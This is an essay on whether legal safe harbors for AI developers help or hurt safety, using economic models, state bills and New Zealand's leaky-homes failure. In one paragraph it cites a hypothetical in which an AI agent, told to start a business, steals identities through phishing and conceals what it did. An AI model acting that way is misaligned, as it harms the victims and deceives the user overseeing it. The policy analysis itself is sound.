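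Immunity may also keep insurers from asking about measure B. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comment on a California policy report, that insurance "likely will not work without liability". A developer that can't be held liable has little reason to buy insurance, so no insurer examines its testing before setting a premium.

### Why regulation and liability work better together

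A legislature could avoid the problem by also requiring measure B, but it often can't tell which firms need B. Steven Shavell, the Harvard law professor whose textbook example appears above, analyzes this kind of ignorance in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). The paper concludes that using regulation and liability together is generally better for society than using either alone.

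In the model, each firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Firms differ in the harm, h, that an accident would cause. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across firms. A firm's best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, so a firm with a higher h should spend more.

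A regulator that can't tell how dangerous each firm is has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous firms spend too little.

Liability lets each firm use what it knows about its own danger, but a firm will spend too little on safety unless every victim sues and it can pay for the whole loss. Victims sue with probability q, and a firm cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where x is its spending on safety, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm.

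When firms must meet a safety standard and can still be sued, those that could do a lot of harm find it worthwhile to exceed the standard. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard, which spares safer firms some needless expense.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a working paper, gives a numerical example in which the harm each firm could do is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard to combine with liability is only $70. Firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm then spend exactly $70, and all the others spend more.

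Shavell's example can be extended to include a safe harbor, which he does not analyze. If meeting the $70 standard earned complete immunity, every firm would spend $70, including one that could do $100,000 of harm. The regulator could raise the standard to $86.12 to compensate, but it would then be relying on regulation alone, which performs worse in this example than regulation combined with liability. Shavell takes the ordinary rule that complying with a regulation doesn't bar a lawsuit as a sign that actual law roughly fits the theory.

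Shavell's regulator can see what precautions a firm takes but not how dangerous the firm is. For AI, the precautions may also be hard to see. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) cites a model by Trebilcock and Winter (1997) in which tort law covers the precautions that a regulator would find too costly to observe. Measure B is such a precaution. An official can confirm that a developer keeps a risk register, but will struggle to judge how hard its testers tried to break the model.

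De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also explain how a modest rule can achieve more than it requires, provided that those who comply can still be held liable. Suppose the developer in the two-measure example has assets of only 45, and a court would find it negligent unless it took both measures. Taking both costs 5 and leaves it owing nothing. Doing nothing gives it a 10% chance of losing 45, an expected loss of 4.5, so it does nothing. Now suppose the law requires A. If the developer takes only A, it pays 2 and still has a 7% chance of losing its remaining 43, for an expected total of 5.01. Taking both is now cheaper, so the developer takes B as well. It would not have done so if A had earned it immunity.

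### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Work that a framework doesn't record can suffer even if the developer remains partly liable for neglecting it. The classic analysis, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), concerns employees. Among other things, it tries to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers would respond to a bonus.

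Their explanation starts from the fact that most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. They give the example of paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drill pupils in the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In their model, tasks compete for the worker's time and attention. A bonus for one task discourages work on the others, because time spent on them reduces the bonus the worker earns. If the worker would have put some effort into the unmeasured task anyway, a bonus for the measured one can leave the employer worse off. The employer may then do best with a small bonus or none, and the case for this is stronger when the neglected task is harder to measure.

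A safe harbor strongly rewards the documented part of safety work. A completed risk assessment gives the developer something to show a judge, while a month spent searching for an unknown failure without finding one may produce only a delay. If the two jobs compete for the same engineers, a manager who wants the protection will assign them to the assessment. On this reasoning, a legislature that wants both jobs done should offer only a modest reward for the documentation, such as treating it as evidence of care.

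The analogy is imperfect because a company can hire more people, while a worker has only so many hours. Still, experienced safety researchers and the weeks before a release are both scarce. Documentation might also help the search for failures instead of competing with it. If testers can use a risk assessment to see where a model is likely to fail, rewarding the assessment makes testing more productive, and the developer may do more of both. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies only where the two tasks compete, and theory alone can't settle whether they do at AI companies.

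### How much developers expect to pay without a safe harbor

The case against safe harbors assumes that a developer would otherwise expect to pay for much of the harm it causes. In the two-measure example, a developer that expected to pay less than 60% of the harm would skip B even without a safe harbor. Similarly, in Shavell's figures, when firms have assets of $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, liability pushes no firm beyond the best regulatory standard, and regulation alone does as well as regulation and liability together.

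Developers' liability is probably weak. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) counts software among the industries whose exposure to lawsuits has mostly been limited. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that judges should expand negligence law to cover economic or emotional injury from a model whose behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This implies that some of these victims have no remedy under current law.

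The strongest version of the objection comes from Weil's own writing. When courts decide whether a driver was careless, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil expects them to ask the same kind of question about AI, namely whether the developer used well-established safety practices. If they do, ordinary negligence law might penalize a developer for skipping standard tests, but probably not for refusing to delay a release. Part of measure B would then have gone undone even without a safe harbor. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that only strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ways of reducing risk.

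Weil also describes a case in which the victims might get nothing under current Rhode Island law. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities with phishing emails and hides what it has done. The user has taken reasonable care. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

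No company could pay for the largest disasters, so Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in near misses. Suppose a misaligned system harms 100 people in a clinical trial, at a cost of $100,000 each, and the jury finds that deploying it also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. Weil acknowledges that current doctrine is an obstacle because it generally requires malice or recklessness, and that the method fails if no near miss comes before the catastrophe.

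Weil wants to strengthen liability where it is weak. Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable in the phishing case if neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen the wrongdoing. This position is coherent, but a safe harbor looks much more harmful next to the liability rules Weil wants than next to the rules most states have. Even under those existing rules, a safe harbor could do lasting damage if it prevented courts from developing stronger ones.

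The objection is also weaker for some harms than for others. SB 3444 would have protected developers from claims over $1 billion in property damage, a sum the largest of them could probably pay, and the source of such a disaster might be easy to trace. Some developers seem to want a shield, which suggests that liability matters to them, though part of the reason could be the cost of defending a lawsuit, which a firm pays even if it wins.

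### Whether the framework can include the missing precautions

The argument also assumes that the framework omits important precautions. In the two-measure example, if the legislature granted immunity only to developers that took both A and B, the developer would spend 5 to take both, and the chance of harm would fall to 2%, as under full liability. Defenders of safe harbors can therefore blame a badly written condition.

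Some proposals try to design a better safe harbor. An exchange in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, discusses a plan under which companies or a standards body would set best practices, and firms that met them would be safe from liability. A correspondent replies that the car industry is already well on its way to a similar system, with safety standards that cover software and, more recently, AI-driven systems, and somewhat independent assessors who confirm that manufacturers comply.

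De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci cite Huber (1985) and Viscusi (1988), who argued that complying with regulations should make a firm immune from liability because regulators are better than courts at deciding how much risk society should accept. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer also think compliance should sometimes rule out tort liability altogether, when an activity benefits society more than it benefits the firm and the risk of litigation discourages the firm from doing it. The two-measure example leaves this problem out of its full-liability case, because it assumes that the developer always pays for exactly the harm it caused. A court that mistakenly blamed careful developers would impose costs that the table does not show.

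Shavell also extends the example to a case where part of the harm depends on a factor that only the regulator can observe. When that factor is worse than firms suppose, the best standard to combine with liability rises from $70 to $81. The combination still does better than regulation alone, because each firm still knows things about itself that the regulator doesn't. In this model, the regulator's superior expertise is therefore a reason for a stricter standard but not for immunity from liability.

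For AI, a regulator may not have that expertise. Weil contrasts AI with nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited operators' liability and required them to carry insurance up to the limit. Regulators knew how to make nuclear plants safe, so they could write rules that served much of liability's purpose. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and that no regulator could write rules to ensure their safety, short of banning models beyond a certain capability. On that view, any framework written today will leave out precautions that matter.

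This claim is strongest for the most capable models. It is weaker for a system that screens job applicants, because the main failures are better understood and a framework could list many of the useful tests. Even there, some decisions are hard to specify in advance. A framework can require a developer to test a system before release, but it can't easily specify how long the developer should wait, because that depends on the test results.

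## The case that safe harbors improve safety

A legislature that uses a safe harbor to reward even a modest amount of safety work could get more of it than it gets now. Supporters point out that a developer today may not know what the law requires, may never lose a lawsuit and may have no risk framework. Critics mostly use a different baseline, a world in which developers pay for the harm they cause.

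### What supporters have asked for

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed to the White House in March a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies would share what they learned about risks and, where appropriate, give officials access. In return, they would get liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and warned that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

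In an August letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane's main safety argument was that federal testers have sensitive information and national security expertise that states lack, so a state should give developers a reason to work with those testers. The argument is persuasive for dangers such as biological weapons, which a state office could hardly test for alone. But the proposal would protect a developer for signing, regardless of whether it kept its commitments or how it performed in the tests. Two clauses of SB 3444, the Illinois bill on mass harm, later had the same weakness.

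OpenAI defended SB 3444 in similar terms. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice, quoted by Tolomia, said that such bills reduce the risk of serious harm while "still allowing this technology to get into the hands of the people". In testimony, Caitlin Niedermeyer criticized a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", and the bill would have stopped applying if Congress had passed overlapping rules. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told Munis that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card". After OpenAI disowned the liability clause, it endorsed the model that California, New York and Illinois share as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This position asks for much less than SB 3444 would have given, because neither the California law nor the Illinois one gives developers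 immunity from private lawsuits, and a single national standard could still be strict.

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would give AI developers immunity in return for disclosure. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, a developer would be immune from civil claims over errors its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish, and keep up to date, a model card describing the model and its limits and a specification of how the model should behave. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office argued that differing state liability rules discourage investment, and that professionals need to know what a tool can't do before they rely on it. The disclosure condition fits the protection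 better than SB 3444's condition did, because a doctor who reads the model card may catch the error. The doctor also remains responsible for the advice, so the patient still has someone to sue.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

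Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to guide companies' behavior. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and most cases are dismissed or settled, so few establish facts or set precedents. Victims receive roughly half of the money paid out in tort litigation, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, the uncertainty left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford liability insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. These are good reasons to want a better way of compensating victims, but they are weaker evidence that companies take too little care, since erratic verdicts might also frighten a company into taking too much.

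### How a vague duty distorts care

Ordinary negligence law requires an AI developer to take reasonable care, but that standard gives little guidance when the technology is new. Calfee and Craswell analyzed how this uncertainty affects a profit-maximizing firm in their 1985 working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, which they followed in 1986 with the article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

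In their model, the firm chooses how much risk, r, to take. A railroad, for example, can run more trains or spend less on equipment to catch sparks. More risk brings the firm a benefit, B(r), and imposes an expected cost, L(r), on its neighbors. At the best level for society, r*, a little more risk would add as much to the neighbors' costs as to the firm's benefit. If the firm knows that the law allows risk up to r*, it will choose r*, because taking less risk would lower its profit and taking more would make it pay for all the resulting harm.

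Now suppose that the firm learns where the court draws the line only after it has acted. Let F(r) be the probability that the court finds r too risky. The firm then maximizes B(r) − F(r) × L(r). If it is at r*, its gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(r*)] × L′(r*) − F′(r*) × L(r*)

Here L′ is the extra harm to others, and F′ is the increase in the probability that the court holds the firm liable. The first half of the expression is the extra harm the firm expects to escape paying for, which tempts it to be careless. The second half is the increased risk of having to pay for all the harm, which makes it cautious. The firm is too careless or too cautious depending on which half is larger.

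The developer with two precautions could make both errors. Suppose it has taken measures A and B and still has a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm. A long legal review would cost $1 million and cut that chance by only half a percentage point, preventing $0.5 million in expected harm. But if the review also cuts the probability that a court finds the developer negligent from 80% to 20%, the developer's expected payment falls from $1.6 million to $0.3 million, so it pays for the review. If courts instead excused developers half the time regardless of their precautions, the developer would skip B, just as it would under a presumption that halved its expected payments.

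A safe harbor can correct both overcompliance and undercompliance. A developer that follows the safe harbor document knows it is protected, so it has no reason to buy a wasteful review. If the document also requires a worthwhile precaution that the developer would otherwise skip, the developer has a reason to adopt it. Calfee and Craswell instead propose adjusting the size of damages or moving the legal standard.

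Their model also suggests that AI developers are more likely to err toward carelessness. Firms become too cautious when crossing the legal line makes them pay for all the harm. If they pay only for the extra harm their carelessness caused, uncertainty about where the line falls always makes them too careless. Negligence law is closer to the second case, because someone suing an AI developer generally has to show that a specific missing precaution would have prevented the injury. A safe harbor would therefore have to get careless developers to do more, since relieving overcautious ones would achieve little.

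Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* why large firms lobby for clear rules and will accept less favorable ones to get them. When a standard becomes vaguer, the same effort is more likely to fall short, which is costly, and more likely to far exceed what the law requires, which earns the firm nothing. This may help explain why OpenAI could endorse the stricter Illinois law, although the outcry over SB 3444 is a simpler explanation.

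### A developer that expects to pay a quarter of the harm

A clear standard doesn't help if the firm could never pay the damages for breaking it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one. A utility with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. Such firms also have less reason to insure. If the firm with $30,000 bought full coverage, 70% of its premium would cover losses it would never have borne. Many of New Zealand's builders could not be made to pay because they had closed or vanished before the owners sued.

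Suppose the developer in the two-measure example expects to pay for only 25% of any harm it causes, perhaps because it has only $25 million in assets or because victims win only one case in four. The other figures, in millions of dollars, stay the same.

| What the developer does | Cost of precautions | Chance of harm | What it pays with no safe harbor | What it pays if A earns immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
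| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A only | 2 | 7% | 3.75 | 2 |
| B only | 3 | 5% | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Both | 5 | 2% | 5.5 | 5 |

Without a safe harbor, the developer takes no precautions, and the chance of harm stays at 10%. A safe harbor makes A the developer's cheapest choice, so it adopts A and the chance falls to 7%. The total cost to society, counting harm and precautions, falls from 10 to 9. Even the victims gain slightly on average, because they bear all of an expected loss of 7 instead of 7.5 of an expected loss of 10.

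The result depends on the developer's background liability, s, which is the share of the harm it would expect to pay for without a safe harbor. Doing nothing costs the developer 10s, and following the framework to earn immunity costs it 2, so it accepts the offer only if s is above 20%. Without a safe harbor, it would adopt B once s is above 60%, where 5s exceeds 3, and would add A once s is above two-thirds.

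| Background liability | With no safe harbor | With a safe harbor for A | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Nothing, 10% chance of harm | Nothing, 10% | None |
| 20% to 60% | Nothing, 10% | A only, 7% | Better |
| 60% to 67% | B only, 5% | A only, 7% | Worse |
| Above 67% | Both, 2% | A only, 7% | Much worse |

These percentages come from made-up costs, and real firms may respond differently, but the same logic applies to other figures. The lower threshold is the cost of the framework divided by the expected harm if the developer does nothing, so a cheaper framework attracts more firms. The upper threshold is the cost of B divided by the harm B prevents. Neither depends on how much safer A makes the system, so a developer would be just as willing to adopt a framework that cost 2 and prevented no harm. The supporters' case therefore holds only if the framework reduces harm.

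Even where the safe harbor makes the system safer, it can also reduce compensation enough to leave victims as a group worse off. This happens once background liability is above 30%. At 50%, they would bear an expected loss of 7 with the safe harbor and 5 without it.

Weaker protection attracts fewer firms. If A earned only a presumption that halved the developer's expected payments, the developer would adopt A only if its background liability was above about 31%. A developer at 25% would not adopt it, which gives supporters a reason to ask for full immunity. But developers between 31% and 60% would adopt A under either rule, and the presumption would still leave victims some compensation.

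Shavell adds that the judgment-proof problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the developer can pay $55 million and courts clearly require both measures. Under strict liability it would do nothing. Under negligence it takes both measures, because they cost $5 million and doing nothing has an expected cost of $5.5 million. Granting immunity for A would then raise the chance of harm under negligence from 2% to 7%. Where courts apply a clear standard, the safe harbor helps only between 20% and 50%.

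The legislature could also require A. If it enforced the requirement, the developer at 25% would do A and its victims would keep their claims, while a developer at 70% would do both. In this example an enforced requirement never does worse than the safe harbor, and it does better outside the 20% to 60% range. Shavell lists direct safety regulation among the remedies for firms that can't pay, along with compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for parent companies and criminal penalties.

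Supporters can answer that a legislature has to be able to pass and enforce the requirement. Colorado repealed its mandatory risk programs before they took effect. A voluntary offer also needs fewer inspectors, because a firm that wants the protection must produce the evidence itself. Illinois has shown that a state can impose requirements on the largest developers, so this argument is strongest for the many smaller firms that such laws leave out.

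### Shared practices and shared information

Liability does not solve a further problem with safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies do too little of it because they pay for it up front and their rivals then benefit from the results. A safe harbor tied to a common framework could at least give firms a reason to adopt what others have worked out. Ball expects the leading developers' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry.

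Insurers could reinforce the safety benefits of a safe harbor. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a cycle in which insurers require best practices, and firms that adopt them generate the data insurers need to set prices and improve the practices. Cyber insurance developed this way, moving from broad, expensive policies to specialized ones that reward specific security controls. Insurers could keep this role if a safe harbor created only a presumption in the firm's favor, which would leave them some risk to price, but not if it granted complete immunity.

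Firms may also disclose more if no one can use the disclosure against them. Ball notes that developers need to share sensitive information about dangers but fear antitrust investigations and worry that an aggressive regulator would use the information against them. Ball therefore prefers a neutral private body and points out that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has an information-sharing agreement. In the March 2025 proposal, Lehane also asked for "strong protections for any company information shared".

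The same fear could lead a developer to keep fewer records or skip tests, because a report that identifies a danger could help an injured person win a lawsuit. This is a strong argument for protecting incident reports, as the White House reportedly advised in November, but that protection is narrower than immunity. A law could keep the report out of court and still let the injured person prove the case with other evidence. SB 3444 would have rewarded developers for publishing a summary of their safety work, but other companies could have learned much more from an account of a failure.

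### Where AI developers stand now

Background liability is the chance that victims win multiplied by the fraction of the loss that the company can pay. If victims would win half the time and the company could pay half the loss, background liability is 25%. For AI developers, the evidence suggests that background liability varies widely with the type of harm and the size of the company.

Claims against AI developers are often hard to prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that AI agents may cause harm in ways that are difficult to predict, so it is hard to show that a developer should have foreseen the harm. A developer may also argue that a user who jailbroke the model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards) broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defense only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could benefit from having weak safeguards.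 It also notes that a developer can already cite its use of voluntary guides to rebut a charge of recklessness, which reduces what a safe harbor adds.

The largest developers could pay for all but the worst disasters. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked whether developers could pay about $20 billion, roughly the most that a company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout was less confident about the start-ups. In mid-2025 Mistral had annual revenue of about $30 million and Imbue less than $10 million, and most of what such companies own is software, reputation and the knowledge of employees who can leave.

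These figures go out of date quickly. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion. A company can't spend its valuation as cash, and could lose much of it within days if blamed for a mass-casualty event. Still, Anthropic could now probably pay a $20 billion judgment. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, a company able to pay $200 billion would cover 20% of the harm, and only if victims were certain to win. Twenty percent is the bottom of the range in which the safe harbor helps.

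Trout thinks that pressures such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more for the leading developers than the limits of their assets. Those pressures could make a developer careless even if it expected to pay for all the harm it caused. A safe harbor would not slow the race, but a framework that all the competitors followed might stop them from cutting the most basic precautions.

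Trout reports that brokers expect existing insurance policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. Insurers have started to exclude AI from some policies, while *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that others are selling cover made for AI. Insurance pays victims, but it preserves the developer's incentive to be careful only if the premium depends on how careful the developer is. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

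Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer pays for a single error. In Trout's example, a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits against a company whose policy has a $5 million limit per claim, and the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

Lawsuits are now testing how much developers owe. By June 2026, the claims against OpenAI included a suit over a teenager's death from an overdose, which also names its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a suit by the state of Florida, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation of the company, according to the firm's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).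 These cases show that families and states are willing to sue, but a complaint is weak evidence of what a developer will pay. If most of the cases settle, as Ball says tort cases usually do, they will also set few precedents for other courts.

Background liability is probably highest when a large company's chatbot injures an identifiable person, because the conversations may show what happened and the company can pay. A safe harbor could easily reduce safety in those cases. Liability is probably lowest when an agent commits a crime that no one intended, or when a disaster exceeds any company's assets, and a developer might not bother to qualify for one in those cases. The supporters' case is strongest between these extremes, such as when a modest company's hiring software might discriminate and the victims could sue but would struggle to prove discrimination.

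## What caused New Zealand's leaky homes

Critics of safe harbors expect firms to do no more than the approved document requires, while supporters reply that firms will at least do that much. Tens of thousands of New Zealand houses rotted, but this counts against deemed compliance only if the builders relied on approved documents. They mostly seem not to have relied on them for the cladding. Most of the walls that leaked were probably built as alternative solutions, which councils could have refused. The approved documents contributed more to the damage at the joints, where one of them accepted sealant as a way to keep water out, and inside the walls, where another accepted untreated timber.

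### How the walls failed

Buildings have always leaked, as Hunn and colleagues observe, but a traditional New Zealand house could cope with some water in its walls. *Changing Regulations for Treated Framing in New Zealand* (Drysdale, 2004) lists four defenses a wall can have. It can deflect rain, drain the water that gets in, dry out, and contain materials that survive some damp. The Mediterranean-style houses of the 1990s were often weak in all four.

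Fashion was one reason the leaky homes had few or no eaves. Hunn and colleagues heard another: district plans limited how much of a site a building could cover, so a developer with a small site could gain floor space by leaving out the eaves.

The cladding was monolithic, meaning that builders coated panels of fibre cement or polystyrene to look like one continuous sheet of plaster. It was also face-sealed, meaning the outer surface was supposed to keep out all the water. These walls still need flashings, the strips that lead water back outside at windows and other junctions. Hunn and colleagues found a general lack of understanding of why flashings mattered, and some walls had none.

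The panel surface could not stay sealed for long. The panels were rigid, but the timber frame behind them moved as it dried and when wind or earthquakes pushed on it. Heat also made the materials expand by different amounts. Joints opened, sometimes quickly, and let in water between storeys, around windows and where handrails ran into the tops of balcony walls. Builders commonly fixed the panels straight to the frame, leaving no cavity for the water to drain into.

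The Building Industry Authority later analyzed inspection reports on leaky buildings and, according to the NZ Forest Owners Association, concluded that leaks were common at junctions and penetrations and that serious structural damage mostly occurred where the cladding had little capacity to dry. Hunn and colleagues saw houses in which substantial parts of the frame had rotted within two years of construction. They urged the Authority to warn the public that balconies held up by untreated timber could collapse.

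Changes on building sites made mistakes more likely. Builders who employed skilled carpenters used to oversee most of the work on a house, and an architect or clerk of works often checked it. By 2002 a large apartment project could involve more than 50 subcontractors, many of whom supplied only labor. The developer might employ the architect only until the council granted consent, and the project manager focused mainly on speed and cost. A cladding installer could work beside a window installer without either knowing how the two products should fit together.

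Zuccollo and Hensen describe these changes as a gradual drift in which the industry gave up one defense after another, at different times and for different reasons. Even the people who warned about a particular change did not foresee how the changes would combine.

### How many homes failed

Early estimates of the damage were far too low. In 2002, Hunn and colleagues assumed that half of the apartments with monolithic cladding might need repairs costing $20,000 each, for a total of $120 million to $240 million over a decade of building. Some people told them that even this was too high.

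They had little data. The best came from Prendos, a building survey company that had inspected 287 dwellings at 50 sites for prospective buyers. About 60% let in an unacceptable amount of moisture. Critics called the sample unrepresentative, and it may well have been, since buyers had some reason to order an inspection.

In the fullest estimate, produced for the government in 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) found that about 42,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 had failed, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion, including repairs and legal and other transaction costs. That is roughly NZ$270,000 a home, so the difference from the 2002 figure comes more from the cost of each repair than from the number of homes. Maurice Williamson, the building minister who commissioned the study, told the NZ Herald that the damage was "much larger than anyone had previously wanted to acknowledge". Only about 3,500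 of the homes had been repaired by then.

The top of PwC's range came from an expert panel that included representatives of home owners and building surveyors. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that the panel expected 89,000 homes to fail at a cost of almost $23 billion, and that the PwC study called this "the extreme view". The panel's members knew the damage first-hand, but they worked with or for the people whose homes had failed.

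### How the cladding was approved

Several pieces of evidence suggest that face-sealed cladding normally came in as an alternative solution, so councils did not have to accept it.

First, the approved documents barely covered wall cladding. An architect who later worked with industry groups and government departments wrote in Building Today that the original E2/AS1, the approved document on external moisture, gave only nominal coverage to three types of wall cladding. The architect challenged readers to find a face-sealed wall in any version of the code before 2004. Hunn and colleagues also heard complaints that the documents did not deal with modern cladding products.

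Councils also had to accept accredited products, but by 2002 the Authority had accredited only 11 products or processes, none of them a cladding. Some cladding makers had applied but did not supply enough supporting information or pursue their applications. Manufacturers told Hunn and colleagues that accreditation was slow and expensive and brought no commercial benefit, because councils readily accepted private product appraisals instead.

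Councils therefore had a choice about most of this cladding, and they approved it. Designers complained that it was hard to get an alternative solution approved, but Hunn and colleagues thought monolithic cladding was an exception that got through too easily. On this evidence, the main failure was poor judgment by officials who were free to refuse. The case also shows how a strict safe harbor can go unused. Cladding makers could have obtained a legal guarantee by providing good evidence, but they declined because weaker evidence got them the same approvals.

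The houses that mostly did not leak support the same conclusion. Group housing companies typically built 100 or more houses a year from a range of conventional designs. Hunn and colleagues noted that these houses generally did not have the leakage problems of one-off and developer-led projects. Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, explains that acceptable solutions were the old prescriptive standards, so they suited conventional houses best. If following the approved documents had been enough to cause the leaks, the group builders' houses should have leaked too. However, these companies also benefited from repeating the same details many times, and might have built sound houses under any rules.

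### Where the approved documents did harm

E2/AS1 was partly to blame, because its clause 3.1.1 accepted proprietary seals and sealants as a means of weatherproofing joints. Hunn and colleagues found that the industry seemed to have widely adopted this as an acceptable minimum, without proper regard for the rest of the wall. They saw much leakage and damage clearly due to reliance on sealants, which workers had often applied badly.

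This is close to what critics of AI safe harbors predict: an official document listed a cheap precaution, and builders treated it as sufficient. The legal mechanism was probably weaker than deemed compliance, though, because the clause on joints did not oblige a council to accept a whole face-sealed wall that it assessed as an alternative solution. Official approval of sealant seems to have mattered mainly because it made the practice look normal, even on walls the document was not written for.

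Hunn and colleagues also attributed some of the leaks to designs that combined several minimum standards, which left no margin for error when one part failed. They saw a similar effect in the drawings that designers submitted for consent. Councils accepted drawings with little detail about how the wall would keep water out, and many designers came to provide only that much.

The documents also influenced what officials checked. The approved documents on structure contained highly prescriptive solutions and detailed criteria for judging alternatives. For external moisture, the verification method covered the windows, doors and cladding of houses in nine lines, and the code relied on phrases such as "undue dampness". Inspectors and certifiers found the moisture clauses so vague that they shied away from them and shifted their effort to structure, where they could tell whether a design passed.

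Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees predicts this kind of shift in effort toward the task that is easier to measure. In New Zealand it happened even though there was no bonus for checking structure and the law required buildings to meet both parts of the code. A regulator who wrote precise AI rules for bias testing and vague ones for dangerous capabilities might see the same shift.

### How untreated timber became an acceptable solution

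Untreated framing is the clearest case in which deemed compliance itself contributed to the damage. New Zealand began treating framing with boron in 1952, and for about 40 years its rules required chemical treatment. Most producers soaked wet timber in a borate solution, which protected it against insects and, as people later realized, rot.

By the early 1990s, builders wanted dry timber, and producers wanted to cut costs and avoid chemicals that had contaminated treatment sites. A large timber company promoted untreated, kiln-dried pine. Drysdale, a wood protection consultant, recounts that the debate covered only borer, an insect that tunnels into wood, because the existing treatment standard listed insects as the only hazard for framing. The evidence suggested that borers did not like smooth, dry timber, so the company had a good case on that narrow point, and opponents could not stop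 the change.

From September 1995, the New Zealand standard NZS 3602 allowed untreated framing if it was kiln-dried and its moisture content in service did not exceed 18%. The Building Industry Authority did not cite the change in B2/AS1, its approved document on durability, until February 28, 1998. According to Standards New Zealand's *Key historical dates for timber treatment regimes*, any earlier use needed consent as an alternative solution. So councils were responsible for approving the timber for the first two and a half years, and after that they had to accept it if the wall met the conditions.

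The 18% condition made this approval much less secure than it looked. A council officer could check that delivered timber was dry but could not know whether it would stay dry inside a wall for decades. The durability document in effect depended on the cladding keeping water out, which was left to the moisture document and the council's judgment. The code also required framing to last at least 50 years but cladding only 15. As Drysdale notes, an owner would have to replace the cladding two or three times during the life of the frame, and any delay could leave the timber wet.

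Untreated timber did not cause the leaks, but Drysdale believes continued boron treatment would have prevented, limited or slowed the rot that followed. The lack of treatment probably added a lot to the repair bill, since a treated frame might have survived until someone noticed the leak. The revised standard later aimed to give framing enough protection for two years or more while the owner found and fixed the fault.

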